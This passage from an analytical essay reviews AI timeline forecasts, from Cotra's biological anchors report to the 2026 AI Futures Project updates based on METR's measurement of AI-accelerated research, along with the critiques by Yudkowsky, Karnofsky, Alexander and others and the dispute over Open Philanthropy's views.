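which gives May 2028.

The starting uplift is uncertain, however. METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2, which it thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4, which may be too high. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 would put the Automated Coder in the spring of 2029, and an uplift of 4 would put it in the autumn of 2027. The dates are only about a year and a half apart because each doubling takes five months.

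The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, and the forecasters guessed how much revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him more confident. But he had chosen each method's settings himself, and AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might unconsciously have favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views.

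The August medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Halstead's 80% interval ran from 2027 to 2050, and Lifland's to 2070. All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, without governments or companies deliberately slowing it down.

### The reported acceleration of 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI.

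*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI alone had therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. The model included AI's effect on research but apparently underestimated how soon that effect would become large.

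The group then kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate. In those simulations, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

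| Forecast | Main basis for the requirement | Milestone | Median or central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Biological anchors | A transformative model is affordable | 2052 |
| Davidson, 2023 | Biological anchors | All cognitive tasks | 2040 |
| GATE, 2025 | Biological anchors | Human-level AI | 2034 |
| Rerun of Davidson's model, 2025 | Share of AI research already automated | All cognitive tasks | Late 2028 |
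| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Time horizons | Automated Coder | Mid-2032 (Lifland) |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Coding uplift, time horizons and revenue | Automated Coder | November 2027 to January 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Several extrapolations, using METR's report | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |

The dates in the table are for different milestones, so comparing them directly can exaggerate or hide some of the disagreement. The group most recently forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, even though this is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder that two of its three forecasters had expected in 2029 or 2030.

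Outsiders can't fully check the evidence for this shift. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from METR's report to protect commercial secrets. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much. According to thezvi's commentary on the report, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the missing parts include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Bottlenecks largely determine whether a twofold acceleration leads to a much larger one.

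The size of the acceleration is uncertain too. If AI again accounts for 80% of it, AI has made progress only about 1.2 times as fast at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 times as fast at the high end. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi accepts much of the case for earlier dates but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%.

METR also measured progress with scores on well-specified tests, which may overstate how well AI does ordinary research. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. On real work at OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. This is a serious problem for forecasts that set the requirement from time horizons, because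 a model could reach the required horizon on tests and still be unable to replace a company's engineers. The problem matters less for coding uplift, which measures how much AI helps people do their actual jobs, but the highest estimates of uplift come from employees' own reports.

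## How did critics judge the method, before and after the results came in?

Hobbhahn and Davidson changed Cotra's numbers and equations but kept her comparison with the brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought the comparison itself was worthless. In December 2021 he published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a long essay written as an invented dialogue in which one character speaks for Open Philanthropy. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, quotes much of the essay and many of the replies in *Biological Anchors* (2022).

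### Does a brain's computation tell us anything about a machine's?

Yudkowsky began with Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI by 2010. Moravec expected it once computers matched the brain, which he put at 10¹³ FLOP per second. Computers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Cotra's explanation would be that Moravec counted the compute needed to run a mind but not the compute needed to train one. Yudkowsky accepted that point but thought Moravec's deeper mistake was to assume, without reason, that a machine would need as much computation as a brain. He argued that adding training compute does not justify that assumption.

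Yudkowsky used energy as an example. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody expects AI to arrive when a machine can draw 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He argued that they presumably use computation in different ways too, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because nobody understands either side of the comparison.

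Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if watts had the same track record as computation. That would require AI to have improved steadily as it used more power, shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and started succeeding at vision and speech as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's.

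This is a good answer to the claim that the two quantities are unrelated, but it gives much less support to any particular number. AI could improve steadily with computation and still need a hundredth of the brain's speed, or 100 times the brain's speed. In Cotra's formula, a hundredfold change in the model's speed changes the training requirement about 4,000-fold. That would move the worked example from 2042 to 2033 if the speed were lower, or to about 2067 if it were higher.

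### Smooth progress or a new paradigm?

Yudkowsky also rejected the steady halving of the requirement. He argued that if researchers build human-level AI in 2040, they will use an approach that nobody has thought of yet, rather than train a brain-sized network with a more efficient version of 2020's methods. Cotra counts such discoveries as part of the halving time, so he tested her assumption against past progress. Halving every two to three years would make algorithms about 50 times as efficient in 2021 as in 2006. Researchers should then be able to repeat any result of 2021 with methods from before the deep-learning boom, given 50 times the computation, which he thought was plainly false.

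Most early comments on the essay were negative. Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both MIRI and Open Philanthropy, replied that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and human research effort by only a few. He thought researchers generally find new methods once they have enough computing power to experiment with them. Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that each algorithm has a range where extra computation helps. At small scales a new algorithm is only modestly better than the old one, but it keeps improving after the old one has stopped.

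Paul Christiano had commissioned a test of this in chess. Modern software could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the computation the winner used. With modern hardware, a competitor could have won for far less than a thousandth of the winner's spending. By this measure hardware matters more, and a 50-fold software gain over 20 years means that compute requirements halved every 3.5 years, as slow as the rate for Cotra's slowest anchor. But Christiano added that the old software basically cannot reach the 2015 standard with any amount of computation, so by that measure software matters far more.

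Cotra's 2020 requirement involves a question of this second kind, namely how much computation existing methods would need to reach a new level. The chess results therefore support Yudkowsky more than his critics allowed. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also support him, because older language networks fell further behind Transformers as the target got harder. These results don't show whether Cotra's date was too early or too late, because the 2020 requirement could be much larger than she thought and also fall much faster.

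Yudkowsky expected new methods to make AI training less like evolution, which finds good designs by chance, and more like a child, who learns a great deal from little experience. The Open Philanthropy character in his dialogue objects that a new paradigm might need more computation, just as deep learning needed more than Moravec had imagined. Alexander found this a strong reply, since Moravec's error had been to expect AI too soon. Karnofsky doubted that a new paradigm would be dominant by 2040. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and in his view the field had changed direction more often before 2012 because it was making less progress.

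In his February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander found no shift of the kind Yudkowsky had described. He identified two breaks in the trends. Training runs began growing faster around 2010, and task lengths began growing faster around 2024, when models started to reason at length before answering. He thought the second break was too small to count as a new paradigm. He still credited Yudkowsky with being right that Cotra's forecast was too late. Yudkowsky had reasoned that if deep learning took until the 2050s, somebody would probably find something better first. Instead, deep learning itself advanced faster than Cotra expected.

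The essay also mentions Platt's law, which says that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's median was 32 years away. Matthew Barnett fitted a line to a collection of past forecasts and found that it matched the law poorly unless he left out every date after 2100, which gave a median of 25 years away. Such a pattern gives reason to wonder how people arrive at their dates, but it doesn't show where any one calculation goes wrong.

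### A bound on the date instead of a best guess

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky concedes most of the critics' points about realism. He doesn't expect anyone to train a transformative model in one enormous run of trial and error. He thinks it's more likely that narrow systems will prove useful, attract money and data, and gradually broaden until some combination of them automates enough research. He also thinks computation is probably not the only obstacle. A climate model tries to include every major influence on temperature, he says, while Cotra's calculation leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter.

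He therefore uses it to decide which probabilities he would find hard to understand.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | Two in three | One in three to 90% |

He based his figure for 2060 on his sense that he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. On most topics he would translate that into a probability of 60% to 65%, but here he lowered it to 50% because he thought such an unusual claim carried a burden of proof.

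The argument is much stronger for late dates than for early ones. If developers can afford every plausible training run by 2060, anyone who expects them to fail has to name some other obstacle. But if they cannot afford the brute-force run by 2036, that is only weak evidence about whether AI will arrive by then, since Karnofsky himself expects a different and possibly cheaper route. The method gives the least support to his upper limit of 50% for 2036.

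He writes that by 2100 it will be affordable to perform as many computations as all animals in history combined. The 2100 budget in Cotra's equations falls far short of that, so his case also relies on better algorithms to make up the difference.

### How much rests on cheaper hardware?

The blogger nostalgebraist, whom Alexander quotes in the retrospective, thought the model was mostly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computation, would continue. If it does, there will eventually be enough computation for anything, even for repeating evolution. Nostalgebraist also pointed out that Cotra had based her algorithmic forecast on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things.

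Alexander says he never fully understood the first objection. He argues that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth, and that the calculation is still useful if this one holds. The comparison is a little unfair to nostalgebraist because the price of hardware, unlike a meteor, is one of the model's main inputs. The rough reconstruction of Cotra's forecast shows how much each trend contributes. Each row below stops one trend and leaves the others unchanged.

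| What stops improving | Affordable by 2050 | Affordable by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 84% |
| Hardware, at its 2025 price | 23% | 30% |
| Spending, at $1 billion | 26% | 62% |
| Algorithms, at their 2020 level | 27% | 62% |

The three trends matter about equally until 2050, so the forecast is not only about hardware. After that, nostalgebraist's criticism is fair, because spending has reached its cap, algorithms have reached their ceilings or soon will, and nearly all further progress comes from cheaper chips. Karnofsky's statement about 2100 is based on this later part of the curve.

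Alexander's own verdict in 2022 was lukewarm. He imagined a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and predicts spaceships for the year when ships grow as large as the Moon. With a little deliberate fudging, Alexander got 2052. He still gave the report some weight, though he said only that he did "not make an update of literally zero". Natural and artificial designs usually seemed to be within a few orders of magnitude of each other in efficiency, and he was convinced by Shulman's account of how new methods appear.

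### Was the algorithmic rate really to blame?

In the 2026 retrospective, Alexander is much more generous. He credits Cotra with foreseeing that AI would improve mainly through more computation, and says her trends for spending and hardware prices were pretty close. In his account, the forecast failed because she put algorithmic progress at 30% a year when it was really 200%. He reports that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, with physical compute growing 3.6-fold and algorithms contributing a further threefold. He says Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year.

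As in the worked example, Cotra's trends for spending, hardware and algorithms together come to about 2.5-fold a year (2.3 to 2.6 depending on the anchor), not 3.6. The 3.6 matches the measured growth in physical compute alone, so Alexander may have used that figure in place of the combined one.

The slip affects his diagnosis. If Cotra had expected 3.6-fold growth, the shortfall would be a factor of three, equal to the algorithmic gain. She expected 2.5-fold growth, so the shortfall is a factor of about 4.3. Faster algorithms contribute a factor of 2.3, and faster growth in physical compute contributes a factor of 1.9. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for a little over half of the gap.

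Alexander also compares Cotra's forecast of slower growth from 2025 onwards with measurements mostly from before then. Nobody yet knows whether physical compute will keep growing 3.6-fold a year. He adds that she ignored the trend towards longer training runs, but her spending figure is the total price of the computation, so renting the same chips for twice as long already doubles it.

Alexander supports his diagnosis with John Crox's 2025 rerun of Davidson's model, which he says predicts AGI in 2030 with Epoch AI's growth rates. With faster growth alone, the model predicts AGI no earlier than late 2034, and the rerun's earliest date also depended on a much lower compute requirement. At 12-fold growth a year and without feedback from AI, AGI in mid-2030 would correspond to a requirement of about 10³³ FLOP, a thousandth of Davidson's figure.

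The compute requirement matters more than Alexander suggests. He argues that the differences between the horizon anchors make little difference when AI has to cross twelve orders of magnitude. At the growth rate he reports, a tenfold increase takes only about a year. At Cotra's rates it takes between 2.6 and 7.5 years for most of the century, and the medians of her short-horizon and long-horizon anchors become affordable 27 years apart. His claim that the medium-horizon anchor alone would have given nearly the same answer is better supported. In the reconstruction, that anchor gives 2043, compared with 2046 for all the anchors together.

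He also thinks METR's measurements have ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is still not AGI. But METR measures how long a task a model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how long a model must run in training before it gets feedback. Language models that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now do tasks that take people hours, which if anything favours short horizons. Also, no one has yet trained a model with as much compute as that anchor requires. Even with a threefold algorithmic gain every year since 2020, the largest known run of 2025 is equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the short-horizon median.

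The most important problem with the diagnosis is the ceiling on algorithmic improvement. Alexander says that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations, but this is true only if the correction covers both the rate of progress and the ceiling. In the reconstruction, entering a threefold gain each year moves the median by about six months, because every anchor reaches its ceiling by the middle of 2030. Removing the ceilings as well moves the median from 2046 to late 2032.

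He nearly discovered this in 2022, when he tried his own numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet. He set the halving time to 1.5 years, much shorter than hers. He also slowed hardware progress, cut the spending cap to 0.1% of GDP, lowered GDP growth to 2% and gave 20% of the weight to each anchor except the genome, which got none. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. The shorter halving time made essentially no difference because algorithms in the model reach their ceilings by then at either rate.

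This also limits the remedy Alexander proposes. Like Hobbhahn, who thought the fixed inputs made the model overconfident, he would have preferred distributions, and he suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis might then have identified algorithmic progress as crucial. But the modeller would have had to treat the ceiling as uncertain too, because varying only the halving time would have hardly changed the median.

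### Kidneys, leaves and the year 2020

Alexander reprinted one reply to the retrospective, by David Schneider-Joseph, in *Open Thread 422* and asked whether everyone had simply missed the point. The reply concerned Cotra's estimate of the efficiency of artificial networks relative to brains. She had compared other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph gives the resulting estimate as 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, plus or minus one, although the final calculation used a single order of magnitude. He pointed out that most of these comparisons have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

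That is awkward, because Cotra's requirement starts to fall in 2020, and comparisons with dialysis machines cannot show whether that is the right starting year. If somebody had made the same comparisons in 2000 and let the requirement halve every 2.5 years from then on, it would have been 256 times lower than hers by 2020. With the ceiling still counted from 2020, the worked example's date would move from 2042 to 2036.

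Alexander had already noticed this in 2022, when he remarked that such comparisons make no sense as stable estimates, because solar panels used to be several orders of magnitude worse than leaves and might one day be better. A researcher who broadly defends the method wanted someone to repeat the comparisons for 1950 and 2000 to see whether the gap stayed the same, in a reply to the December 2025 forum post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*.

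Cotra's one check against the AI of 2020 was to compare existing systems with animals of similar computing power. She judged that DeepMind's StarCraft program was about as impressive as a honeybee. Alexander said he had no idea what that meant. The check is very loose, but it means the estimate depended partly on what AI could do at the time.

### Could a modeller get any date?

Another reader suspected that social pressure had more or less determined the late date in advance, and that mistaken inputs were not the real reason for it. If Cotra had assumed faster algorithms, the reader thought, she would have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. The reader considered this the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not dishonesty. As evidence, the reader noted that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, although she attributed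 most of it to further thought and discussion rather than to events.

Alexander replied that looking into the details had made him believe this less. Cotra had only one relevant study in 2020, so she had little freedom in choosing the rate of algorithmic progress, and rounding the study's result up would still have given a date that was far too late. The reader answered that her 2022 update made about five changes that moved the date earlier, and none of them was a faster rate of algorithmic progress. She therefore had other ways to reach an earlier date in 2020 if she had wanted one.

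Yudkowsky raised a similar objection against people who used the model to argue for early dates. In the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Kokotajlo recalled that he had changed each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was right and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked why people don't admit that the intuition comes first if the method gives 2030 or 2050 equally well. Kokotajlo thought that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure. He accepted that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, and said that intuition is still central to his own forecasts.

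The objection has some force, because people who entered their own numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet got medians of 2030, 2036, 2065 and about 2090. Someone who already expected AI around 2050 could therefore reach that date without noticing any bias. Alexander noted in 2022 that the forecasting site Metaculus also had a median of 2052, and that a survey of 352 AI experts had given 2062. He wondered whether such agreement was reassuring or suspicious. The agreement should count for little as independent confirmation.

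But a model with many inputs can be checked one input at a time, and people have since checked several of them. Hadshar could show by 2023 that the tournament's spending forecast was too low, and measurements have shown that Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress was too low as well. Nobody can check an unexplained hunch about 2050 this way. The 2020 requirement and the improvement ceiling are much harder to test, and they are also the inputs a modeller could most easily adjust to get a particular date.

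### Did the report mislead Open Philanthropy?

Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, invited insiders to correct a charge he had been making in private, that the foundation had held badly mistaken views about AI, let them control its funding, and promoted them at the expense of saner ones. His two examples were Cotra's report, with its median of about thirty years, and Carlsmith's, which put the risk of catastrophe from AI at around 5%. He recalled staff telling him in person that both reports represented the foundation's view, and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to start from them.

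He wanted any defence to include evidence that people who expected AI sooner had real power over substantial sums before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. For him, it was not enough that the foundation tolerated dissent or conceded a 10% chance by 2036. He compared the foundation to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces, while others call people to the lifeboats, that the ship has a 10% chance of sinking as early as next week.

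The researcher who had asked about 1950 and 2000 agreed that thirty years and 10% were fair summaries of the foundation's beliefs around 2020. But the researcher said these figures had made little difference to its grants for technical research, because funders almost always prefer to plan for early arrival, when their work has more influence. The researcher, who had worked at a centre the foundation supported, also recalled a foundation staff member refusing to share an opinion in case grantees adapted their views to it. Another respondent thought that most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at earlier dates and higher risks than Yudkowsky had alleged.

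Davidson's report gave a much earlier date than Cotra's and came out two months after ChatGPT, so a cynic might suppose that the foundation published it only once early dates had become respectable. Someone who worked on the report replied that the basic model had existed since at least December 2021 and a nearly final version was ready well before ChatGPT.

Yudkowsky had included Oxford's effective altruists in the charge. Toby Ord, one of them, answered with forecasts he had collected in 2017 from eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, including himself. Their medians ran from 2024 to 2079, and the middle of the group was 2034. This is good evidence against the claim about Oxford, but it is not evidence about the people who controlled the foundation's money.

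Critics also disagreed about whether Cotra had been wrong at all. Barnett pointed out that her definition of transformative AI requires a lot of economic growth. He still considered a median of 2050 reasonable for AI that meets that definition, and his own median was around 2045. A commenter added that Yudkowsky's record might not end up looking better than hers, since in 2017 he had bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. Yudkowsky answered that it is better to say "I don't know" than to say a lot of wrong things. He said he had given a direction for Cotra's error only because people would otherwise have pressed him for one.

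Owen Cotton-Barratt had seen the reports as earnest attempts to work out what was true and to let others argue with the reasoning. Yudkowsky accepted that the staff were earnest but did not think this excused them. He thought they had ended up with beliefs that suited their funders and friends because they did not realise how hard that is to avoid.

Most of this evidence is recollection by people with a stake in the answer, including Yudkowsky, whose institute had sought the foundation's money. The defence is fairly convincing about technical research, where several people independently describe a preference for early scenarios. It is weaker on efforts to warn the public or persuade other institutions. The researcher who defended the technical grants did not know how the foundation treated such efforts, and a median forecast of thirty years would have made them seem much less urgent.

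The forecast's error was also largest in the early years. With threefold algorithmic progress a year and no ceilings, the reconstruction gives a 68% chance that a transformative model is affordable by 2036, compared with 20% on Cotra's inputs. A foundation that planned around 2050 would have lost far more by believing the lower number than one that already directed most of its grants at early arrival.
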